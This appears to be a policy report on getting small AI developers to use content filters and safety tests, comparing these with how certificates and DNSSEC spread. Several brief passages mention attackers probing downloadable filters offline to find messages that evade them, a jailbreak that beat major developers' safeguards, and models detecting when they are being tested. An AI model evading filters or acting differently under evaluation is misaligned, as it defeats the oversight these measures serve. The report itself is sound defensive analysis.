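| Maths, coding and general questions | Llama Guard 3 8B 0.06%, ShieldGemma 9B 0.23%, Granite Guardian 4.1 8B 0.65% | *SingProbe Technical Report* |
| Written instructions for an assistant | Qwen3Guard 8B 0.43%, WildGuard 0.62% | *PGuard* |
| Clinical questions | Granite Guardian 3.2 3B 3.8%, ShieldGemma 2B 5.3%, Llama Guard 3 1B 7.4% | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* |
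| Real conversations with a chatbot | WildGuard 5.47%, Qwen3Guard 8B 13.02% | *PGuard* |

Any of the filters in the first row would barely affect a maths tutor. A health start-up using Llama Guard 3 1B would block about one in 14 harmless questions. At a false-positive rate of 13%, the application in the example would wrongly block about 13,000 requests a day. That figure is probably too high, since some real conversations that *PGuard* counted as harmless may have been harmful.

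The threshold makes a large difference too. Qwen3Guard labels some messages "controversial", and the developer decides whether to block them. On the maths, coding and general questions, blocking them raised the 8B version's false alarms from 0.02% to 0.16%. Letting them through lowered its F1 score on the harmful requests in HarmBench from 0.93 to 0.84.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) found that specialised filters raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models but can miss more harm outside the categories they were built for. In *PGuard*, Qwen3Guard 8B scored only 0.09 on questions about dangerous biology. These exam-style questions resemble ordinary science, so a filter that caught them all might also block many students. A standard free filter could be nearly useless for a small lab whose model is unusually capable in biology.

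Large labs face the same trade-off. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company released its Fable 5 model with a very broad biology filter and then worked on narrowing it, because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release. Anthropic has researchers to do this work, but most small developers have to accept whatever error rate they get.

A second check can reduce the number of harmless messages blocked. A faster filter screens every message, and a slower, more accurate one checks only those the first flags. In the example, the slower filter would check 1,089 messages a day instead of 100,000. If it cleared 90% of the harmless ones, about 100 wrong blocks would remain. *PGuard* tested this arrangement on attempts to trick a model and found that it raised the overall score from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely by removing false alarms.

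### Azure's filters are on and hard to remove

By default, Azure blocks hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm of medium or high severity in both the user's message and the model's reply. It also checks the user's message for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, and checks the model's reply for copyrighted text and code. Microsoft says the four main filters also apply to most of the other companies' models that Azure serves through an API.

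Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes how developers can weaken these protections:

| Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Block only high-severity content | Any customer, by moving a slider |
| Switch off the jailbreak or copyright checks | Any customer |
| Label content in the four main categories without blocking it | Approved customers only |
| Switch off any of the four main filters | Approved customers only |

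Adjusting the slider takes a few minutes, although Microsoft's instructions could mislead a developer. The "low" setting blocks the most content because it covers everything from low severity upward, but one page calls it the least restrictive.

Getting approval is much harder for a small company. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and *Configure content filters* says that customers without an account team can't currently get one. Most small developers must therefore keep the high-severity filter on.

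*Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes how Azure's content filters affected a start-up that handles sensitive conversations. The company had already set its filters to block only high-severity content when Azure blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless. Removing every phrase that anyone might misread didn't help. Bell applied for permission to turn the filters off, and Microsoft refused because the company was "Unmanaged". Bell called this "a serious blocker" for a product that had taken a year to build.

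Under the adoption condition, extra hours of paperwork can persuade a developer to keep a filter, but no amount would have persuaded Bell's company. It could move to another host or run an open-weight model itself, and then Azure's filter would protect nobody. This is one customer's account, and Microsoft's assessment of the prompt isn't public. It still shows a weakness in the rule, which lets only large customers ask for an exception even though a small company may have an equally good reason.

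If Microsoft opened the label-only setting to everyone, small developers could measure false alarms on their own traffic. Microsoft could then grant exceptions based on those results instead of account size. But developers who meant to allow harmful content could also use the setting, so Microsoft would need to limit it to a short trial.

### Google turned its filters off in two steps

Google's adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. The default used to be on, and Google removed it in stages:

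| Models | Default for most adjustable filters |
|---|---|
| Before the updated Gemini 1.5 models | Block content with a medium or high probability of harm |
| Updated Gemini 1.5 models (September 2024) and Gemini 2.0 | Block nothing, but give the developer scores |
| Gemini 2.5 and later | Off, with no blocking and no scores |

Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, announced the first change on September 24, 2024. They said developers could then choose the settings that best suited their products. They also promised fewer refusals. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called it "a welcome change". A copy of Google's 2025 documentation hosted by Apidog lists both the old default and the new one.

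Google's *Safety settings* now gives a different reason for leaving the filters off, which is the model's "inherent safety". This means that Google has trained Gemini to refuse harmful requests itself. Developers cannot turn off some protections, including those against content that endangers children.

Turning on the other filters is free and takes a few lines of code, but a developer first has to realise they are off. One sample in Google Cloud's guide still labels the old blocking threshold as the default, so a developer who copies it could easily assume the filters are working.

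Google's reason has some support. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* placed the filter Llama Guard 3 1B in front of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that already handled most high-risk medical questions well. The measure of unsafe replies fell from 1.6 to 0.1, but the measure of safe, helpful replies also fell, from 96.2 to 1.3, because the filter blocked the questions before the model could direct people to proper help. A careful answer may help someone who asks about an overdose more than an error message would.

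That result concerns one small model and one type of question, so it doesn't show that Gemini needs no filter. Neither Google's announcement nor its current guide gives figures for how much harmful content the filters used to catch. The argument is also weaker for hosts that serve fine-tuned open-weight models, because they can't assume that the original training still works. A filter would add more protection there than on Gemini.

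Comparing Azure and Gemini would be useful because both offer free filters, but only Azure turns them on by default. Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have published how many developers change the settings, though research on defaults suggests that most developers on each service keep them. Even if a very high share of Azure developers kept the filters on, the figure would be hard to interpret, since small customers can't turn the main filters off. Google's figure would be more informative because it would show how many developers choose a free and easy filter when they don't have to.

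### Do free filters give false security?

A week after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, Nolan reported in Fortune (*OpenAI's new safety tools*, 2025) that some experts feared the filter would give companies a false sense of security. Because anyone can download it, attackers can try thousands of messages on their own computers until one gets through, then use that message against a company that relies on the same filter. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that releasing the models "can help attackers as well as defenders".

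OpenAI referred Nolan to its announcement and technical report. The report lists two limitations, one about accuracy and one about computing, and neither addresses Krueger's objection. ROOST comes closer to a reply in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, where it argues that closed systems concentrate risk, that open tools let everyone study and improve them, and that nobody can withdraw gpt-oss-safeguard now that it is public. A small developer who has seen a free service disappear may value that last point most.

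Two outside experts defended the release. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term harm but stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of Oxford University argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway. His group had recently found, by accident, a method that got past the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. Trager still considers free filters useful against people who don't try as hard.

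Krueger and Trager can both be right, because a free filter can stop many casual attempts at misuse and still fail against someone who has studied it. A company that installs a filter may be less safe than before if it then relies on the filter to give its assistant access to customers' bank details. Suppliers can reduce this risk by publishing how often a filter misses harmful requests, including those from people who have studied it, alongside its false-alarm rate.

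A filter also protects only the applications that keep it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and a person who wants a harmful answer can run an unfiltered copy at home or use one of the many model servers left open on the internet.

### How filters compare with certificates

Content filters have only some of the five properties that helped certificates spread. The host's choice can make up for some of what they lack.

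Software can check that a filter is on by sending a test message that should trigger it, as Microsoft tells Azure customers to do. It can't confirm that the filter's decisions are right, though, because people disagree about what is harmful, and what counts as harmful depends on who is asking.

**Each additional user costs almost nothing if the filter is a classifier attached to the main model.** Any filter uses computing for every message, so its cost grows with use, but an attached classifier adds only a few percent to the computing bill, which a host can absorb. A separate large model is too expensive for most hosts to give away.

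A host's own filter works with a developer's existing software, apart from the code that handles errors. Developers who run an open-weight classifier have to connect it themselves.

The fastest classifiers add very little delay, so the main problem is now false alarms. How often these occur varies with the subject, and a default filter that suits a maths tutor may make a health assistant unusable.

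Users usually can't tell when a content filter is missing. The only sign of a filter is a refusal, and the model may have refused without one. Parents choosing a homework assistant for a child would have to ask the company or test it with harmful questions themselves.

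## Giving small developers safety tests they can run and read

A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer patients' questions about their medicines may make the model safer or more dangerous, and it can find out only by testing. Free software now automates much of this testing, but the start-up still has to decide what to test, whether to trust the result and what to do about it.

| Step | What free software does | What the start-up still has to do |
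|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the risk | Lists common risks | Work out whom this product could harm, and how |
| 2. Choose the test | Supplies ready-made tests | Pick one that fits, or write its own |
| 3. Run the model | Sends the questions and records the answers | Connect the finished product, including its filters |
| 4. Grade the answers | Has another model grade each one | Check a sample of the grades |
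| 5. Interpret the score | Calculates averages and margins of error | Judge whether the result matters for patients |
| 6. Decide | Nothing | Launch, fix the model or give up |
| 7. Publish | Saves the results and can draft a report | Explain what the test didn't cover |

Running the model is almost fully automatic. Grading is also automatic, but the grades are sometimes wrong. The work in the right-hand column has no equivalent in renewing a web certificate.

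### Inspect Evals and SimpleAudit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released its testing toolkit, Inspect, for free in May 2024. AISI worked with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute to build Inspect Evals, a catalogue of ready-made tests for the toolkit. Allaire writes in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that tests of AI agents used to be slow and complicated to set up, and that a developer can now run one with a single command. The safeguards section of UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* includes tests of whether hidden instructions can make an agent leak data and whether a model lies under pressure.

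The catalogue has grown to more than 120 tests, which people must maintain. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from 2025, lists users' complaints. Some tests crashed, others gave wrong results without warning, and updates to other software could break a test or change its behaviour unnoticed. Users therefore checked the tests themselves, which duplicated work. Arcadia Impact had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. Donors supplied $50,000 to cover the gap for three months.

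In May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting new tests into its own package and now lists tests that their authors maintain elsewhere. *About the Register* explains that thorough checks on every test had put contributors off and that the work had become unmanageable. Most quality checks now inform users but don't keep a test off the list. Small developers get more choice, but they have to judge quality themselves, which is hard without a safety specialist. The users that Arcadia Impact names are mostly government institutes and research organisations, not start-ups.

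SimpleAudit is a safety-testing tool meant for smaller organisations. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, built it with Norway's Directorate of Health. One model plays a persistent user and pushes the model under test over about five turns, and a third model grades the conversation. A hospital can run all three on its own computers, so no data has to leave the hospital. SimpleAudit offers packs of scenarios, including eight on general safety and eight on health, and developers can add their own.

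Petri and Garak are also free, but they suit different needs. Petri, from Anthropic, holds conversations with the model as SimpleAudit does, but looks for unexpected behaviour and rates 38 aspects of it. It uses about 1.7 times as much text as SimpleAudit, so it costs more to run. Petri is the better choice for a developer who doesn't know what might go wrong, and SimpleAudit for one who wants to compare two versions of a model. Garak checks a model for known weaknesses.

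### What one test costs

The start-up compares its fine-tuned model with the original. It uses SimpleAudit's 16 ready-made scenarios on safety and health and writes eight more about medicines. Simula estimates that 24 scenarios of five turns cost $3 to $6 per run with OpenAI's models. The start-up tests each version ten times, which produces 480 conversations. Staff time costs $75 an hour, as in the earlier example of a content filter.

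| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the models | 20 runs at $3 to $6 | $60–120 |
| Installing the tool and connecting both versions | 2 hours | $150 |
| Choosing the risks and writing eight scenarios | 4 hours | $300 |
| Reading 40 conversations | 4 hours | $300 |
| Interpreting the results and deciding what to do | 2 hours | $150 |
| Writing up the results | 40 minutes | $50 |
| **Total** | **12 hours 40 minutes** | **$1,010–1,070** |

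Two of these times are based on published figures. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects, SimpleAudit's developers allow six minutes to read and grade a conversation. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that an experienced writer needed 40 minutes for a detailed model card. The other times are guesses, and a first-time user could easily need twice as long.

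Running the models makes up only 6% to 11% of the total cost, so free computing credits would save the start-up very little. A funder could help more by paying experts to write good medical, legal or educational scenarios that many developers could reuse.

After the next change to its model, the start-up could reuse its scenarios and test only the new version. That might take four hours and cost $330 to $360. If it changed the model every month, it would spend about $4,600 to $5,000 on testing in the first year, compared with the two cents per domain name that Let's Encrypt spent.

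Large public tests can cost far more to run. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, who maintain Inspect Evals, report that volunteers who add tests to it often check them on a sample limited to $100 or 10–20% of the questions. The maintainers warn that a sample can miss rare but important failures.

### Reading the score

SimpleAudit's grader rates each conversation from 4 (the model handled it well) to 0 (a critical failure). The overall score is:

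**score = 100 × sum of ratings ÷ (4 × number of scenarios)**

Suppose a model passes four of eight scenarios (4 points each) and has two medium failures (2 points each), one serious failure (1 point) and one critical failure (0 points). It earns 21 of 32 points, a score of 66. A model with five minor problems (3 points each) and three medium ones would also score 66, but with no critical failures. The start-up should therefore look at the number of critical failures as well as the score, because one dangerous answer about a dose matters more to a patient than several clumsy ones.

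The score also changes from run to run. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested SimpleAudit on eight Norwegian scenarios in *When No Benchmark Exists*. For ordinary models, a single run typically landed 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, and with nine runs the gap fell to 0.9. If a developer tests two versions once each, a five-point difference is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

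Question-and-answer tests have the same problem, and a better calculation can help. Suppose the start-up puts the same 400 questions to both versions, and the original gives 80 unsafe answers (20%) while the fine-tuned version gives 100 (25%). If it treats these as two separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 10.8, so the rise could be due to chance.

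Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing the versions question by question instead, which requires no extra questions. The start-up records +1 where the new answer is worse, −1 where it is better and 0 where nothing changed. The interval is the average difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation ÷ √number of questions). If 40 answers became unsafe and 20 became safe, the interval runs from a rise of 1.2 points to a rise of 8.8, so the model has very probably become worse.

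### How often automatic graders are wrong

All these calculations assume the grades are right. Graders do best when they have a reference answer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 compared models' answers with a summary of the expected unsafe answer. It agreed with each of two human checkers on 95% or 96% of 100 examples, and the checkers agreed with each other on 97%.

Graders do worse when the task calls for more judgement. *MHSafeEval* (2026) used a model to grade harm in 100 conversations between counsellors and clients. The model agreed with human experts 78% to 87% of the time, but if most of the conversations are harmful, a grader can agree often by calling nearly everything harmful. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39 here, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

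A developer can't fix the problem by adding a few points to every score, because graders err in different directions. In one part of *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with memory, the grader raised 112 false alarms and missed two violations. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, three of four graders missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. One of them, Fanar, missed about 20 violations for every false alarm in one set-up. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders' reliability also varied with the language and the type of harm.

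Small graders need the most caution, but a hobbyist who wants a completely free test on a home computer may have room only for one of these. Gautam and colleagues compared local graders with GPT-5. Of the conversations that GPT-5 rated as serious or critical failures, the smallest grader, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% as minor problems or passes. Graders with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 disagreed with itself this way 4% of the time.

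GPT-5 can be wrong too, so these figures don't show how well any of the graders agree with people. SimpleAudit's developers write on Manifund that the validity of model graders is "largely unmeasured". They asked for $20,000, partly to have people grade 500 conversations, and they think it plausible that affordable graders will do badly. A funder who wants more small developers to test their models should probably pay for this work first, because wider use of an unreliable grader would mostly give developers false reassurance.

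### A pass depends on the test and the use

A safety score describes how a model did on one set of scenarios, with one tester and one grader, so even a perfect grader couldn't make it equivalent to a web certificate. A certificate shows that its holder controls a domain, which is true or false regardless of what the site is for.

Gautam and colleagues compared two open-weight models, Borealis and Gemma 3, for use in Norwegian public services. Across 36 scenarios, the largest Borealis scored 43.7, six points more than the matching Gemma, and had critical failures in 15.3% of scenarios, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. But Borealis had more critical failures in the scenarios about language, so an agency could prefer either model depending on its work. Borealis was still not safe enough to use, because it passed only 21.7% of the scenarios outright.

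Scores also depend on the tester, the model that plays the user. When GPT-5 was the tester, it pushed so hard that even the safer models scored badly, and the differences between them almost disappeared. A developer who wanted a flattering score could choose a weak tester. Gautam and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the tester, grader and scenarios with every score. They also say that SimpleAudit does not certify a model for use.

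A score can also reflect the filters around a model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had perfect scores because their providers' filters blocked every harmful request before it reached the model. A start-up that uses the same filtered service gets the same protection, but the scores don't show how the models themselves would have answered. The start-up with the medicines assistant should therefore test both the model and the finished product, with its filter and instructions.

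Public tests also become less useful over time, because their questions end up in training data and models then score well without being safer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten free content filters and found that performance fell by up to 57.2% on new prompts. Contamination of the training data is a likely cause, though the new prompts may have been harder. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Amin Karbasi of Cisco says that if every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training on it. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, adds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

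A small developer may train on test questions without knowing it, because a dataset downloaded from the web can contain them. *AIR-BENCH Live* addresses this by generating new questions with an automated process that needs little human review. The new questions were harder on average than the old ones, so a developer can't compare this year's score with last year's unless somebody reruns the old model on the new questions.

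### Testing each model once for everyone

Thousands of developers start from the same few open-weight models, so it makes little sense for each developer to test the original model. A model hub or a public index could test it once and publish the result. Abbas and colleagues propose a shared database of trusted results for this reason. Simula reports that CAISS, a centre in Norway, has run SimpleAudit ten times on each of 21 models, using scenarios such as welfare claims and child protection.

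Netan Mangal, an AI security engineer, asked for $13,400 on Manifund to extend an index called OSMSI from one open-weight model to more than 20. That is at most $670 per model, with no salaries included. Mangal also plans to keep some questions private and publish the gap between each model's public and private scores, which would help reveal models trained on the public questions.

Testing the 200 most popular models on Hugging Face at $670 each would cost $134,000 and cover about half of all downloads there. Testing every fine-tuned version would cost far more. Developers were adding 180 to 210 fine-tuned versions of Qwen each day in 2026, and testing those alone would cost about $120,000 to $140,000 a day.

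A fine-tuned version of a model in an index may not behave like the original. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that some methods for removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models fail after fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model less safe, as it did with the Llama derivative that lost 14 points on safety tests. Mangal proposes measuring this loss on a few models, which would warn developers but not give them results for their own versions.

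The index also can't account for a start-up giving the model patients' records or connecting it to a pharmacy. It may therefore be most useful to small developers as a baseline. If it published the exact settings and the original model's answers to the public questions, a developer could run the same questions on its own version and compare the answers one by one. Not having to run the original model would halve the number of runs and leave more time for testing scenarios specific to the product.

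If a shared index uses a faulty test, everyone who relies on the index gets the same wrong result. A funder should therefore set aside money for outsiders to repeat some of the tests.

### What happened when templates wrote the documentation

Publishing a result looks like the easiest step to automate. Hugging Face has offered model card templates with preset headings for years, so its hub shows how developers use them.

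Many developers leave the difficult parts of their documentation blank. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 378 cards and found that 8.79% of sections were empty on average, most often those on intended use, training data and evaluation data. Hugging Face's *Extracting Insights from Model Cards Using Open Large Language Models* listed the most common subjects in model cards, and the template's placeholder "More Information Needed" came ninth.

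Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from October 2022. Of these, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Hugging Face introduced a card-writing tool and new templates that December. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024) followed models with at least three likes until September 2023. Cards became longer from the middle of 2023, but the share with a section on risk, bias or safety had reached only 15–20%, up from 10% three years earlier. The data end nine months after the tool was introduced, so they cannot rule out a later effect.

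Automation did work for one section of the cards, the one on environmental impact. Only 2% of the cards Liang and colleagues studied included it, but training software had written 542 of the 639 that did. Without the software, the share would have been 0.3%. The software could fill in the section because it had estimated the emissions during training. An evaluation tool could add its score to a card in the same way, along with the date, the grader and the model version tested, but it couldn't explain whether the test suited the product.

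Generated text has since become common in model cards. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models and found that about 30% of those derived from other models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". On average, a derived model's card was about half as long as the original's, although fine-tuning may have changed the behaviour users need to know about.

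Better software for writing model cards could fill more of the gaps. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 popular models from their files and research papers. Just over half of the cards were entirely correct, and most of the others had only minor errors. The software did worst on sections that need judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, and it relied heavily on the research papers. Small developers seldom publish a paper, so their cards would probably be worse. The software also has no results to report if nobody has tested the model, and a fluent paragraph about safety could make that harder to notice than if the section were blank.

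Cards for popular models are now fuller. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 such cards. In a broader sample of 100 cards, though, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that developers often mentioned safety evaluations but rarely described them in depth. To get useful results, a hub should ask a few questions that developers can't answer with general warnings, such as which test they ran and how many critical failures it found.

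### Have free tools led to more testing?

The best evidence comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It rated how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, harmful content, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

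The gap partly results from the method. The researchers searched for outside papers that evaluated one of the subjects, so each of these papers necessarily covered its subject, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out. Still, developers clearly published little, and their reports on bias and environmental impact became less detailed over time. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

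Quarterly figures from Reuel and colleagues allow a rough comparison before and after AISI released Inspect. Of the subjects they cover, harmful content is the closest to the tests that Inspect Evals and SimpleAudit supply. The average detail on harmful content was 1.1 across the 56 models released in the year to June 2024 and 0.8 across the 88 released in the next 15 months. The mix of developers changed during this time, so the fall doesn't mean that free tools reduced testing, but there is no sign in these figures that the tools increased it.

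Interviews with ten people at organisations that develop models suggest why. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said good methods didn't exist for most of the subjects, and a third lacked research staff. A free tool can help with the methods and save some staff time, but it doesn't give a company a reason to test.

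The study provides little direct evidence about small developers. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees didn't represent smaller organisations. They also left out models that developers had fine-tuned for particular uses, and they studied social impacts rather than dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. They could count only what developers published, and some developers may have run free tests and kept the results private.

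Nobody appears to have measured how many small developers use Inspect Evals or SimpleAudit. SimpleAudit's team lists low adoption among the project's main risks and hopes to reach users through Norway's health authorities. Those authorities can ask for a test before they choose a model, which gives suppliers the business reason the interviewee described.

### How safety tests compare with certificates

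Safety tests run before launch, so they don't slow the product or block users' questions. Of the five properties that helped certificates spread, this is the one where safety tests do best and content filters have the most trouble. A bad test result can still delay the launch.

Tests also work with most existing software. SimpleAudit can connect to more than 35 companies' services and to models on the developer's own computer. Connecting a finished product, with its database and other tools, takes more work.

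The time required is a bigger problem, because each additional developer has to choose scenarios and read conversations. Shared tests of the original models reduce this work but can't replace it.

A machine can check that a test ran, on which version of the model and with what score, but not whether the grades were right or the test suited the product. Users usually can't see that a test is missing. A hub could show them the date of the last test and whether the model has changed since. Both facts are easy to check and don't look like a promise that the model is safe.

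## Choosing who sets the default and when to require it

Few customers can tell when a small developer has no safety test or filter, so few complain. Someone else has to supply these measures or ask for them. A funder can't approach every small developer, but it can approach the far fewer organisations whose tools, services and contracts those developers depend on.

### Who can act for many developers at once

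| Who | Developers it reaches | What it gains by acting | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Start-ups that call a model, and teams and labs that rent its machines | Less abuse to deal with, and a selling point for cautious customers | Computing costs, and customers whose products suffer |
| Model hub | Fine-tuning teams, small labs and hobbyists who publish or download models | Less malware and fewer stolen accounts | Staff time, and some uploads to other sites |
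| Software library | Fine-tuning teams, small labs and hobbyists, once they update | Fewer security flaws to fix in a hurry | Goodwill, when an update breaks someone's program |
| App store | Start-ups and hobbyists who publish phone apps | Fewer harmful apps | Review time, and fees from the apps it rejects |
| Maker of a coding agent | All four kinds, if they let the agent write the set-up | Safer products for its users | Some speed and simplicity |
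| Large customer | Start-ups and small labs that sell to it | Fewer incidents, and evidence to show its own regulator | Some suppliers, and perhaps a lower price |
| Insurer | Companies that buy cover, so hardly any hobbyists | Fewer claims | The cost of checking, and clients who prefer a laxer rival |

The adoption condition differs for each of these organisations. Adopting safetensors was an easy decision for Hugging Face because the format also made loading faster. A cloud provider that switches on a content filter pays for the computing and may lose customers. Funders should therefore expect to pay more, or wait longer, for default filters than for default file formats.

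Cloud providers can act fastest because they can change a setting for every existing customer overnight. But a hobbyist who runs a model at home has no cloud provider, customer or insurer, so a default can reach them only through the model hub, the library or the coding agent they use.

Coding agents are the newest of these routes. When a developer asks an agent to build a chatbot, the agent often chooses the library, the host and the settings, and an inexperienced developer may never change them. The agent's maker could have it add a filter and a password to every public application unless the developer objects. This would cost the maker very little, but the agent won't maintain the filter afterwards unless someone runs the agent again.

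App stores already require some safety measures. Google Play, for example, requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. These rules don't apply to a start-up that only has a website.

Large customers reach fewer developers but give them a strong reason to adopt safety measures, as they did with Cyber Essentials. Insurers could offer a discount for the same measures, but they would first need enough claims data to know whether the measures reduce losses.

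### Four levels of pressure

An organisation that sets a default can simply supply a measure, or it can also put pressure on others to adopt it. Four cases from internet security show what happened at different levels of pressure. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the four methods.

| Pressure | Measure | Starting point or comparison | Result | What many people still didn't do |
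|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic supply | Signed records of where Python packages come from | None before the feature existed | 17% of uploads in 2025 | Check the records |
| Payment to intermediaries | DNSSEC, which protects domain names | 0.8% of .com names in 2017, with no discount | 52% of Dutch names in 2017, now 61% | Replace the signing keys |
| Refusal of service | Sender checks for bulk email | – | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users | Have forged mail blocked |
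| Outright requirement | Two-factor login at GitHub | 16.5% of active users in 2022 | 95% of the contributors told to use it in 2023 | – |

### Python packages that sign themselves

PyPI, the Python Package Index, hosts the software packages that most Python developers install, including those for AI. Someone who steals a maintainer's password can upload a malicious version of a popular package. This is easier to detect when releases carry an attestation, a signed record that a release came from a particular project's automated publishing process.

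*Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the feature, explains how it works. The maintainer first sets up trusted publishing, which lets a service such as GitHub upload releases without a stored password. The standard publishing tool for GitHub then gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, signs each release and uploads the signature. The tool has done this automatically since October 29, 2024, and about 20,000 packages were covered immediately without their maintainers having to change anything.

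In 2025, according to PyPI (2025), 17% of uploads carried an attestation and just over 20% came through trusted publishing, so roughly four in five of the uploads that could easily have had an attestation did. The default worked well for projects that had already set up trusted publishing, but it did nothing for the rest. The number of projects with trusted publishing grew from about 19,600 in November 2024 to more than 50,000 at the end of 2025. During that time PyPI extended it to more services, and a series of phishing and password-stealing attacks gave maintainers another reason to switch.

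Adoption rates depend heavily on which packages are counted. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found attestations on only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across PyPI and three similar sites. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found them on 40% of sampled PyPI packages that release new versions regularly. An abandoned package gets no new releases, so publishing tools cannot affect it. The higher figure is a better guide to what active developers do, although the sample favoured frequent publishers.

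The developers this default reached also seem to have been the careful ones. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages from source code and confirm that the result matched the published file. Even when they ignored the attestations, their success rate was 16.5 to 39.9 percentage points higher for packages that had one than for packages in general. Using the attestation added at most 3.6 points.

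Few people or programs check the records. Python's usual installers didn't check them when the feature launched. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) gave coding assistants packages with various signs of trustworthiness. The assistants checked the attestation in only 4 of the 192 trials where the package had one. A developer who leaves installation to a coding assistant therefore can't assume it will check the attestation.

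Refusing packages without a record causes problems while adoption is still patchy. pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, has an optional setting that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro tried it on the 1,000 most-downloaded packages and found that 16 failed to install. One legitimate security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the failures. The setting flagged 17 malicious releases, but attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding the missing evidence.

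### Discounts for signing domain names

DNSSEC adds signatures to the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, so that computers can detect forged entries. It is complicated to set up and brings a domain's owner little direct benefit, so few owners ask for it. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, often run the DNS for their customers and can sign all of those names at once.

The organisations in charge of the Dutch .nl and Swedish .se domains gave registrars a discount of a few per cent on each signed name. In *DNSSEC Operational Practices*, van Rijswijk-Deij (2018) compared the companies that run the DNS for these domains with those that do so for .com, where there was no discount:

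| Domain, July 2017 | Names signed by large operators | Names signed by small operators |
|---|---|---|
| .nl | 62.9% | 8.5% |
| .se | 62.8% | 4.8% |
| .com | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Large operators signed far more domain names than small ones, but only where they got a discount, which is fairly strong evidence that the money mattered. Small operators ignored the discount because they had too few names to gain much from it. *Incentivizing the adoption of (new) standards* (Wullink, 2019) reports that the Dutch registry, SIDN, was offering 4 to 20 cents a name for other standards in 2019, on a wholesale price of €3.40. At 20 cents, a registrar with 100,000 names gains €20,000 a year, while one with 500 names gains €100.

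The registries did more than offer financial incentives. SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* calls discounts the main driver, but it also describes years of work on free DNS software. It dates the Dutch scheme to 2015, whereas SIDN Labs' *XXL detection of DNSSEC validation errors* describes mass signing from August 2012, so a simple before-and-after comparison for .nl is unreliable.

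Norway's experience is more useful for a funder with a limited budget. Its registry, Norid, introduced DNSSEC at the end of 2014 and offered registrars a 10% discount on signed names. It also ran free training, improved the free software it gave registrars and let them sign names without asking each owner. Registrars signed a large share of names within months. Once signing is part of a registrar's standard service, the registrar has little reason to stop. The discounts ended in 2017, yet more than half of Norwegian names were still signed in July 2026, according to Norid.

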